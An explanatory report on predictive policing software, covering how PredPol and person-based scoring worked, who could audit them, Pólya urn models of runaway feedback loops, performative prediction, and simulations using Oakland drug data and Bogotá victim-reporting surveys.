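# Predictive policing audits and what they teach about overseeing high-stakes AI in use

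## What predictive policing is and who checks it

Predictive policing means using software to forecast where crime will happen, or which people will commit it or suffer it, so that police can act first. The idea relies on the well-established fact that crime clusters. A Seattle study cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that half of the city's reported incidents over fourteen years occurred on 4.5 percent of its blocks. Sergeants have long sent extra cars to the streets they thought were worst, but with predictive policing an algorithm picks the streets.

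*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven agencies to develop models. The practice continues. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol has units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over.

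Predictive policing tools are of two kinds. Place-based forecasting predicts where and when crime is likely, usually as small boxes on a map. Person-based scoring uses a points system or a statistical model to rank people by their predicted involvement in crime. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of the proceedings of an expert workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe stresses that either kind has two components, the forecast and what police do about it, and that the second matters more. Police may respond badly to a good forecast or not act on it.

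### From a crime report to a box on the map

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, was one of the first place-based tools and, according to the nonprofit newsroom The Markup (2021), the most widely used. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of how it was used day to day. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company.

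In the Los Angeles trials, the process began when someone reported a crime, such as a smashed car window, and the police filed a report. Once an hour, software on the police server encrypted the new reports and sent the address, date, time and crime type of each to cloud servers, which converted the address into map coordinates. At 4 a.m. the program re-estimated its settings from the previous 365 days of crime and scored every 150-by-150-metre square. A patrol commander logged on, printed a map of the twenty highest-scoring squares for the shift (usually twelve hours) and handed out copies at roll call. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time between radio calls, and they chose what to do there.

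The commercial product kept nearly the same format, with boxes about 500 feet on a side, but used a longer crime history. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes an algorithm that analyses ten years of crime data.

The scoring formula comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while:

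λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

- λ_r(t) is the expected rate of crime in box r at time t, in crimes per day.
- μ_r is the background rate of the box, meaning its long-run level of crime. The program estimates it from past crimes in the data, without census figures or a list of bars and car parks.
- t_i is the time of an earlier recorded crime i in the same box, and the sum Σ runs over all of them.
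- θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off.
- ω sets how fast the effect fades. The average delay before a follow-on crime is 1/ω days.

To find these values, the program starts with a guess. It uses the guess to calculate the probability that each past crime was an aftershock of an earlier one, re-estimates the values from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle.

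As a made-up example, let θ be 0.2, so that five crimes set off one more on average, and let ω be 0.1 per day, for an average delay of ten days. A new crime then initially adds θω = 0.02 to the rate. Box A is a shopping street with a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, about seven a year, and no recent crimes. Box B has a background rate of only 0.01 but had burglaries one day ago and five days ago. Its rate is 0.01 + 0.02·exp(−0.1) + 0.02·exp(−0.5), or about 0.01 + 0.018 + 0.012 = 0.040. That is twice box A's rate, so B ranks higher. After another thirty days without a crime in either box, B's rate falls to about 0.012 and A ranks higher again.

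A box on the map marks a place that ranks above its neighbours for predicted risk, but a crime there may still be unlikely. Even at its peak, box B has about a 2 percent chance of a crime in a twelve-hour shift.

The formula depends entirely on what police have recorded, and nothing in it refers to race, income or any individual. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) separates these records into two kinds. A *reported incident* begins with a member of the public telling the police, as when an owner phones in a stolen car. A *discovered incident* is recorded because an officer was present to observe the offence, as when a patrol finds someone carrying drugs. The balance between the two depends on which crimes a department feeds into the formula. Los Angeles used PredPol for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, which victims mostly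 report themselves. But in the crime reports that The Markup obtained from Plainfield, New Jersey, marijuana possession was among the most common categories, and nothing on a report showed whether an officer or a resident had started it.

### From an arrest record to a knock on the door

Person-based scoring can use much simpler mathematics. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme, ran alongside PredPol. Analysts at each local station read the day's arrest reports, investigation reports and field interview cards (the notes officers write after stopping someone), looking for violence or guns. When a name caught their attention, they did a "work-up". In the original scheme, a person received five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for any earlier arrest with a handgun and five for any violent crime on record, plus one point for every "quality police contact"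 in the past two years. A gang member on parole with four of these contacts would score 14.

The twelve highest scorers in each area went on a list of "chronic offenders". An analyst produced a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts, for officers to see at roll call and on the computers in their cars. The bulletin carried a warning that it did not by itself justify a stop or an arrest. The area commander assigned officers to follow up by sending a letter, checking for warrants or parole compliance, or knocking on the door. The commander expected an update every two weeks.

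Chicago used a more statistical method. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes models that scored everyone arrested in the previous four years for their risk of shooting someone or being shot within the next eighteen months. In the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND considers it debatable whether a points list like the one in Los Angeles is a prediction technology. The distinction makes little difference to the people listed, because officers visit them in either case.

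Two surveillance tools are relevant here because they also direct police action, although they don't forecast anything. Gunshot detection systems such as ShotSpotter use networks of microphones to detect gunfire, estimate its location and alert the police. The alerts can also enter the crime data, as in Plainfield, where police filed them among the city's crime reports. Face recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video frame with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. An investigator may treat a match as a lead, which sends officers to a particular person.

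### Reading the numbers

*Dosage* is the recorded time police spend in a place the software has flagged. In the Los Angeles trials, for example, the average stop in a flagged box lasted about twenty minutes. Anyone checking a forecast needs to know the dosage, because they can't tell from crime records alone why no crime followed a police visit. The forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the offender off.

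*Hit rate* is the share of predictions or alerts that are followed by a matching recorded event. In Plainfield, The Markup excluded the boxes that police had visited and found that 32 of the remaining 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault matched a report, a hit rate of 0.6 percent. To judge whether that is good or bad, we need the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens anyway and so the hit rate that boxes placed at random would have.

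Vendors and researchers often quote the share of all crimes that fell inside a box instead of the hit rate, and the two figures can look very different for the same forecasts. On 117 days in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues withheld the algorithm's boxes from patrols and counted the crimes that fell inside them. At 40 boxes a day, there were 4,680 boxes, and they captured 46 of the 986 crimes on those days. That is 4.7 percent of the crimes, but a hit rate of just under 1 percent. Mohler and colleagues estimated that random boxes would have captured 1 percent of the crimes, or about ten, which implies a base rate near 0.2 percent. The forecasts therefore captured almost five times as many crimes as chance would, yet about 99 in 100 boxes contained none of the crimes they were meant to predict.

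In a *runaway feedback loop*, a system's decisions shape the data it later receives, so its estimates drift away from the true rates. Suppose the software sends an officer to neighbourhood A. The officer logs a drug offence, which raises A's score, and returns the next day. The same offences in neighbourhood B go unrecorded because no officer is there to see them. Points systems carry a similar risk. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the Los Angeles department, told the National Academies workshop that each police stop raised a listed person's score and therefore the chance of another stop. Patrols can also bias the data downward by deterring crimes that victims would have reported. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for police intervention, and they suggest adding patrol times and locations to later versions.

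### Who can look inside

The vendor sees the most because it holds the code, the forecasts for every client and often the patrol logs, but it also has a product to sell. When Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, reviewed PredPol, it knew of no independent analysis of the software's efficacy, only the 2015 study that company executives had co-written. PredPol's founders did publish the underlying algorithm. Whitcher notes in *Quantifying Injustice*, an essay for the American Mathematical Society, that many competing programs lacked this openness. Publication let outsiders rebuild the model and run it on data they chose, although the code a company sells years later may differ from the published equation.

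A police department owns the crime records and can find out what its officers did with a forecast, but it may never hold the model. In Chicago, a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from data without names, and the department matched the results back to individuals. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the department had not received the algorithm by the time it announced in August 2019 that it would end the programme. Many departments would struggle to test a model even if they had one, because nearly 70 percent of US departments employ fewer than 25 officers.

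Inspectors general are public watchdogs with legal access to an agency's records, and a review by one is an *official audit*. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General examined the databases behind the programmes under review, visited eight police areas and downloaded a month of data on patrol visits from PredPol's site. Its legal access did not help with many of the chronic offender bulletins, which stations had thrown away or never kept. The auditors focused on how police used PredPol and did not test its forecasts against later crimes.

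Journalists and academics have no right of access, so their *outside investigations* rely on leaks, public requests and luck. The Markup found PredPol's forecasts in an unsecured cloud storage folder. The forecasts covered 38 jurisdictions, but only eleven shared arrest data and only one shared enough dosage data to analyse. Nearly all the others replied that they had no dosage data or that it was not public. The Markup published the results in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), ten years after Los Angeles officers first patrolled with the software. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who specialises in the field, told the reporters that "no one has done the work you guys are doing".

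Courts have the strongest powers but use them least often. A judge can order a department or a vendor to produce documents and answer questions under oath, but only if somebody sues, and people who never learn of their score have no reason to sue. Litigation can also open records to others. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the city's list only after a lengthy legal battle.

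Few kinds of consequential software have received as much scrutiny over as long a period as predictive policing tools. Los Angeles began using PredPol in 2011 and Chicago began scoring people in 2012, so the evidence covers years of ordinary use as well as pilots. Mathematicians, trial designers, auditors, reporters and litigants examined overlapping sets of tools, most of them independently of the vendors, so their findings can be compared. Chicago's scores, Operation LASER and Geolitica have all ended, which makes it possible to ask which warnings proved right and which kinds of scrutiny changed anything. However, the best-known programmes are not a representative sample. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told the National Academies workshop that they come mostly from large, well-resourced departments. Brayne added that the effect of the person-based programmes on crime remains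 largely unknown, because police applied them unevenly and kept too little data.

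## Mathematical models of runaway feedback

A police department that trains its forecasts on its own patrol records may mistake where its officers went for where crime happens. Ensign and colleagues proved that this can occur even if officers record exactly what they see. Their proof uses a Pólya urn, a container of coloured balls in which each draw changes the odds of the next one. Eggenberger and Pólya proposed the urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. In *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, Renlund (2010) gives the example of a doctor for whom each infected patient makes it more likely that the next will be infected too.

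### One officer and two areas

In a simple urn model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If they see a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. An area's share of the balls is therefore both its share of recorded crime and its chance of getting the next day's patrol.

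At first, the urn contains only discovered incidents. An officer who visits an area discovers a crime with probability equal to the area's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B. Ensign and colleagues count the system as successful if each area's share of patrols equals its share of crime.

Suppose the two rates are equal, so the patrols should be split evenly. Days without a crime leave the urn unchanged, so only the days that add a ball matter. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance that the first three additions are red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For red, black, red it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and black, red, red gives the same, so the order makes no difference. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the draws therefore behave as if someone had picked a share for red at random, once, and then drawn every ball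 with that fixed probability. The proportion of red balls settles on this random share, which has nothing to do with crime.

That share, x, follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts n_A and n_B:

f(x) ∝ x^(n_A − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_B − 1)

This distribution has a mean of n_A/(n_A + n_B) and gets narrower as the starting counts grow. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the red share ends up near 61.6 percent, usually within three points, although the correct figure is still 50. The formula does not include the crime rate. Early luck fixes the split for a department with a short history, while a department with a long history roughly keeps the split it started with. If an officer instead chose the area each day by tossing a fair coin, the records from the two areas would even out.

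Now let the rates differ. If red has share x, the officer adds a red ball with probability xλ_A, which raises the share in proportion to 1 − x. The officer adds a black ball with probability (1 − x)λ_B, which lowers the share in proportion to x. The average push on x is therefore proportional to

xλ_A(1 − x) − (1 − x)λ_B·x = (λ_A − λ_B) · x(1 − x)

If A has a crime rate of 10 percent and B has 11 percent, this is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so x keeps drifting toward 0. By Renlund's limit theorem for urns, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100 percent with probability 1, although B has only 11/21, or 52.4 percent, of the crime.

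The theorem describes the very long run, and convergence can be extremely slow. According to a result in Pemantle's survey, the losing area's count grows roughly as the winning area's count raised to the power λ_A/λ_B, here 10/11. Suppose both areas start with ten recorded crimes and chance events give neither an advantage. For B to hold two thirds of the records, its count has to grow by a factor of 2^11, or about 2,000, which takes nearly 800 years at one patrol a day. With rates this close, a real department would retire its software long before the records approached the limit, and chance events in the first few months would matter much more than the long-run result.

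### Adding reports from the public

Most crime data also contain reported incidents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. The weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1, set how much each kind of record counts. The replacement matrix gives the average number of balls that go into the urn each day (fractions are allowed):

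| | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A | w_r·r_B |
| Officer visits B | w_r·r_A | w_d·d_B + w_r·r_B |

In the long run, new balls have to arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn. Setting A's share of the new balls equal to x and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

w_d(d_A − d_B) · x(1 − x) = w_r · [(r_A + r_B)x − r_A]

Ensign and colleagues took their numbers from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland. The two regions with the most recorded incidents, which they call Top1 and Top2, had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. Let Top1 be area A, assume that officers and residents both record crime at these true rates, and give the two kinds of record equal weight. Multiplied out, the equation becomes

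−0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0

and its roots are 0.599 and −7.08. Only a root between 0 and 1 can be a share, so Top1 ends up with 59.9 percent of the patrols. To check, put 0.599 back into the matrix. Top1 gains 0.5 × 3.69 × 0.599 + 0.5 × 3.69 = 2.95 balls a day and Top2 gains 1.98, so Top1's share of the new balls is again about 60 percent. The correct share is 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent. Anyone repeating the calculation should know that the solution printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of the square root. That sign picks the valid root when B has the higher crime rate. Here A does, so the minus sign gives −7.08 and the formula needs a plus.

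Rearranging the quadratic shows what controls the size of the error. When residents report at the true rates, the correct share is x_true = r_A/(r_A + r_B), and

x − x_true = [w_d(d_A − d_B) / w_r(r_A + r_B)] · x(1 − x)

The error grows with the weight on discovered incidents and with the gap between the areas. For the two Oakland regions it works out as follows:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols to Top1 |
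|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues interpret this result pessimistically. Feedback stops mattering only if the department almost entirely ignores discovered incidents or if the areas have nearly the same crime rate, in which case there is little point in forecasting. The table also supports a less pessimistic reading, because even a modest flow of honest reports turns a runaway loop into a fixed error. At equal weights, the error in the table is three percentage points. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, equal weights would send 53.6 percent of patrols to B, compared with a correct 52.4. The danger therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. A forecast of car theft, which owners report, belongs near the top of the table, and a forecast of drug possession belongs near the bottom.

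### Discarding records to repair the loop

The urn goes wrong because discovered incidents depend on where patrols go. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, about 90 percent of discovered incidents will come from A even when the two areas are identical. Ensign and colleagues propose a repair in which an officer who finds a crime draws another ball and adds the new record only if the ball's colour represents the other area. A discovered incident in A is then added 10 percent of the time, and one in B is added 90 percent of the time.

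Over 100 days with a crime rate of 10 percent in both A and B, the officer spends 90 days in A and finds nine incidents, of which 0.9 are kept on average. The ten days in B produce one incident, which also adds 0.9 on average. In general, if p is the share of patrols going to A, the urn gains an average of pλ_A(1 − p) red balls and (1 − p)λ_B·p black balls a day. Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates, λ_A to λ_B, which is what the department wanted to learn.

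Survey statisticians use a closely related method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which wastes less data than discarding because it keeps every record. It divides each record by the probability of having collected it (inverse-probability weighting), so that people the survey was unlikely to reach count for more. For patrols, it would count each of the nine incidents in A as 1/0.9 and the one in B as 1/0.1, for a total of ten in each.

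Reported incidents need no such correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues discard only discovered incidents, but they also give more weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. Going by the averages in the matrix, discarding is enough by itself, because both kinds of record then arrive in the ratio of the true rates.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on the Oakland numbers. The urn started with 609 balls for Top1 and 379 for Top2, the historical incident counts. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each for 1,000 days. With discovered incidents alone, the unrepaired urn converged to sending every patrol to Top1, while the repaired urn settled near the correct Top1 share of 56.7 percent. When discovered and reported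 incidents had equal weight, the unrepaired urn settled at the wrong share, and the repaired urn again came close to the correct share. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when balls never disappear, but the drift must then be slower. By Pemantle's growth rule, an urn that starts at 609 and 379 would on average have reached a Top1 share of only about 70 percent after 1,000 days.

Police records can differ greatly from estimated crime rates. In a second comparison, Ensign and colleagues paired Top1, which had 609 recorded incidents, with a randomly chosen region that had only seven. That region's estimated rate of drug use was 2.36 a day, nearly two thirds of Top1's. The repaired urn still moved toward the correct split, which gives Top1 61 percent.

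They then tried the repair on the PredPol algorithm, using Lum and Isaac's version of the code. Each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days and sent the officer to one of the two regions with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. Over 300 simulated years, the unmodified forecasts swung widely and did not converge to the true ratio. When the researchers filtered the incoming records by the discard rule, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true ratio. The filter changes only the program's inputs, so a department could apply it without seeing the vendor's code. The department would need to know how likely each area was to get a patrol, which requires good dosage records.

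### Changing the assumptions

The urn splits patrols in proportion to predictions, but PredPol's maps in the Los Angeles trials showed only the top twenty squares, so the twenty-first got nothing. In the two-area model, the equivalent rule sends the officer each day to whichever area has more recorded crime. If only incidents discovered by patrols are counted, the area that starts ahead keeps all the patrols, even if it has less crime. Adding reported incidents may not fix this. Suppose Top2 starts ahead in the equal-weights example. It gains 2.82 balls a day from patrols and reports together, while Top1 gains 1.85 from reports alone. The officer therefore never visits Top1, although it has about 30 percent more crime. The 60 percent result fails under this rule, and so does the repair, because there are no patrol observations to reweight from an area that officers never visit.

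Softer versions of the same rule also cause problems. Pemantle describes economic models of competing technologies in which buyers favour the market leader by more than its market share. These urn models end in a monopoly for one technology, and because of chance events early on, it can be the inferior one.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tried top-ranked allocation on a larger scale. They scattered invented crimes uniformly at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and fed them to a PredPol-style model. Hotspots formed anyway, and they concluded that the choice of model can create a feedback loop even with unbiased data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, doubt this conclusion. Only the ten top-ranked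 cells received police, so patrols would have bunched together even if the model had scored every cell the same, and no hotspots appeared when Chapman and colleagues switched off the feedback. The objection seems right. The experiment shows that a ranked list combined with scarce patrols can create hotspots out of noise, but not that the earthquake formula is the cause.

Another assumption is that records of both reported and discovered crime follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solutions might not work without it. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents of A report 60 percent of it and residents of B report 30 percent. A system that uses only reports has no feedback loop, yet it sends two thirds of patrols to A. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues in which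 low reporting caused some districts to receive too few predicted hotspots. Discovered crime can also misrepresent the true rate. If drug dealing happens on the street in A and behind closed doors in B, the repaired urn estimates the rate at which officers can see crime. Patrols still concentrate in one area, as in the runaway result, but it is now the area where crime is easiest to observe.

Patrols in the model also never prevent crime. If a patrol deters burglars, reports from that area fall, its score drops, and the next patrol goes elsewhere. This spreads patrols out, and in data made up mainly of reported burglaries, it could outweigh the urn's tendency to concentrate them. But residents might also report more crime when an officer is present, which would concentrate patrols further. The urn model includes neither effect, so it can't show which is larger.

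With more than two areas and only discovered incidents, the area with the highest crime rate still takes all the patrols. The discard rule no longer gives the correct shares, however, because it relied on the factor p(1 − p) being the same for A and B, and with three areas the factors differ. If the crime rates are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the correct shares are 50, 33 and 17 percent. But if the officer keeps a record only when another draw gives a different colour, the shares drift to 60, 40 and 0 percent, and the area with the least crime loses all its patrols. Dividing each record by its area's patrol probability avoids this. But in a city with thousands of squares, an incident from a square patrolled one day in a thousand counts a thousand times, so one chance sighting can distort the map. Ensign and colleagues expected their solution to extend to more regions but foresaw difficulties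 with such small probabilities.

*Decision making with limited feedback* (2018) extends the problem to any number of officers and regions. Each officer can catch one crime a day, and the department wants to minimise the crimes it misses. It can't observe those, but it can observe idle officers. Suppose three regions have 2, 1 and 4 crimes and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers. It misses five crimes and has two idle officers. The difference, three, equals total crimes minus total officers, which no deployment can change. So a deployment that minimises idle officers also minimises missed crimes, and the department can learn from what it sees. The paper's algorithm tries out different deployments, and its average daily shortfall against the best fixed deployment shrinks toward zero.

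In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018), Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues prefer to allocate patrols so that two people who commit the same crime in different districts are equally likely to be caught, rather than in proportion to crime. If officers stop people at random, this rule requires patrols in proportion to population, whatever the crime rate. If officers can identify offenders perfectly, the fair allocation depends on how crime varies from day to day in each district. Elzayn and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about how crime varies, any method that guarantees a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. If daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate will reach a fair allocation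 without such extreme deployments.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictive policing is one case of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

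Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. In their version the source depends on the model: D(θ) stands for the data that appear after someone deploys a model with settings θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

- A *stable* model θ_S has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself: Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ. Retraining on the new data returns the same model.
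- An *optimal* model θ_O has the lowest error when every model faces its own data: Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is also easier to check. A developer can test for it by collecting data after deployment, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. To prove that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it receives never contradict it.

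The Oakland urn shows the difference. Suppose the forecast is the probability that the next recorded crime is in Top1, patrols follow the forecast, and error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. At equal weights, the stable forecast is 59.9 percent, with an average error of 0.240. The optimal forecast is about 68.5 percent. Only 62.6 percent of recorded crimes would then be in Top1, so the forecast doesn't match the records, but its average error is slightly lower, at 0.237. By sending more patrols to Top1, the department makes its records more lopsided, and lopsided records are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to learning. Both forecasts are above the true 56.7 percent, and the optimal one is further from it.

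Retraining does not always reach a stable model, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. In the Oakland example at equal weights, each round of retraining cuts the remaining distance to 59.9 percent by about two thirds. But Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, warn that retraining can settle on a model far from optimal, or even on the worst one available.

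The condition on small changes fails when police patrol only the top twenty squares, because a slight change in a forecast can move a square on or off the list. Suppose two areas each report ten burglaries a week, a patrol halves the number, and the patrol always goes to the area with the higher forecast. If the forecast is higher for A, next week's records show five burglaries in A and ten in B. Retraining then makes the forecast higher for B, and a week later it is higher for A again. Any forecast that ranks one area higher is wrong as soon as police act on it. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a stable model may not exist in such cases, and that one can be computationally hard to find even when it does. They propose choosing at random among several models. In the burglary example, the department could toss a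 coin each week between a model that forecasts 7.51 burglaries in A and 7.49 in B, and one that forecasts the reverse. Each area would then average 7.5 burglaries a week. Both models would be off by about 2.5 in each area, but retraining on the combined records would barely help, because the best single forecast, 7.5 for each area, would have almost the same error. Farina and Perdomo proved that a stable mixture exists however strongly predictions affect the data, and that developers can find one after deploying relatively few models.

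A stable mixture can still represent a bad allocation of patrols. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, and showed that they are often undesirable. The urn updated only with discovered incidents is an extreme case. Once every patrol goes to area B, a forecast that all recorded crime will be in B is correct every day. An auditor who compared this forecast with the department's records would find no errors, even though nearly half the crime was in A.

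## Simulations with data from real cities

Checking whether police records have drifted away from crime requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Health surveys that ask people about drug use provide one for illegal drugs. *To predict and serve* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared survey data with what PredPol's published algorithm would have forecast in Oakland, California. Software developers disputed the article, and later simulations have partly settled the argument.

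### Drug records in Oakland

Lum, a statistician, and Isaac, a political scientist, built a synthetic population, a list of invented residents whose mix of age, gender, race, household income and home location matches the census. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how likely each resident was to have used illegal drugs in the past year. If residents with the same profile each had a 20 percent chance, they would mark about one in five of them at random as drug users. They counted the marked residents in each area to map drug use without relying on police records.

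Whitcher reports that the estimated rate of drug use was about the same across Oakland, so some areas had more users mainly because they had more people. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in part of West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where more residents were poor or non-white. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, it flagged the places where arrests were already concentrated. Patrols that followed the forecasts would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people who were neither Black nor white at one and a half times the rate of white people. Estimated drug use was similar across these groups, though slightly higher among white people, at just over 15 percent.

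Patrols added nothing to the data in the first run, so this disparity came from an imbalance that was already there, not from a feedback loop. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added arrests in the flagged squares, and the algorithm predicted more and more crime there.

The comparison depends on the estimate of drug use. Oakland may differ from the country as a whole, and people may lie in surveys, although they have less reason to lie to a health researcher than to a police officer. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum notes that the comparison also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. This is doubtful for dealing, but possession made up about 65 percent of the recorded incidents, according to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Drug use away from home could explain some of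 the mismatch, but probably not a 200-fold gap.

### The dispute over drug data

PredPol has repeatedly called such criticisms off-base, according to The Markup, and points out that its algorithm does not use data on race. But the algorithm produced the disparity in Oakland from times and places alone, so the absence of race data does not rebut that result.

The developers' better reply concerns the type of crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, relay PredPol's statement that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, likewise said its models covered property and violent crime and relied on reports from victims. If these statements are accurate, Lum and Isaac tested the algorithm on data that the vendors excluded from their products.

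Lum and Isaac answered that they chose drug crime because a health survey existed to check the records against. Their data also included incidents that had not led to an arrest, which they considered very similar to PredPol's data. They argued that anyone expecting a different result from crime reports would have to believe that police know about crime everywhere equally but make arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods. This argument holds for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it, but not for burglary. Victims could report burglaries fairly evenly across a city even if police find drugs mainly where they look for them. Their broader point, that uneven reporting by residents also biases forecasts, does apply to burglary.

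### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested this point with a simulation that had no arrests or patrols. They needed crime reporting rates for individual districts within a city, which the US national crime survey does not publish, so they used Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 urban districts. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5 to 18 percent across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

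The researchers simulated six years of crimes with a type of formula used to model earthquakes. They removed crimes until each district had the number implied by its population and victimisation rate, and treated the rest as the true crimes. To get the reported crimes, they deleted the share that victims in each district would not have reported. They then fitted a forecasting model of the same type twice, once to the true crimes and once to the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each version selected the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime, about 6 percent of the city. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times. Because the forecasting formula closely resembled the one that generated the crimes, they could attribute the difference between the two versions to reporting.

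The version using all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The version using only reported crimes shifted hot spots toward districts where victims reported a larger share of crimes. Usaquén, where victims reported 13 percent of crimes, got only about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where they reported 28 percent, got about a quarter too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15 percent, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the earthquake formula was not the cause.

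Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots closer to correct in many districts, but often placed them in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and by chance victims report two in one square and none in the other. Dividing by the district's reporting rate of 0.13 turns the two into about fifteen and leaves the zero at zero. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. Victim surveys also usually record where people live rather than where the crime happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a newer method for finding places whose crime records differ from those of similar places, but this does not measure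 how much crime is missing.

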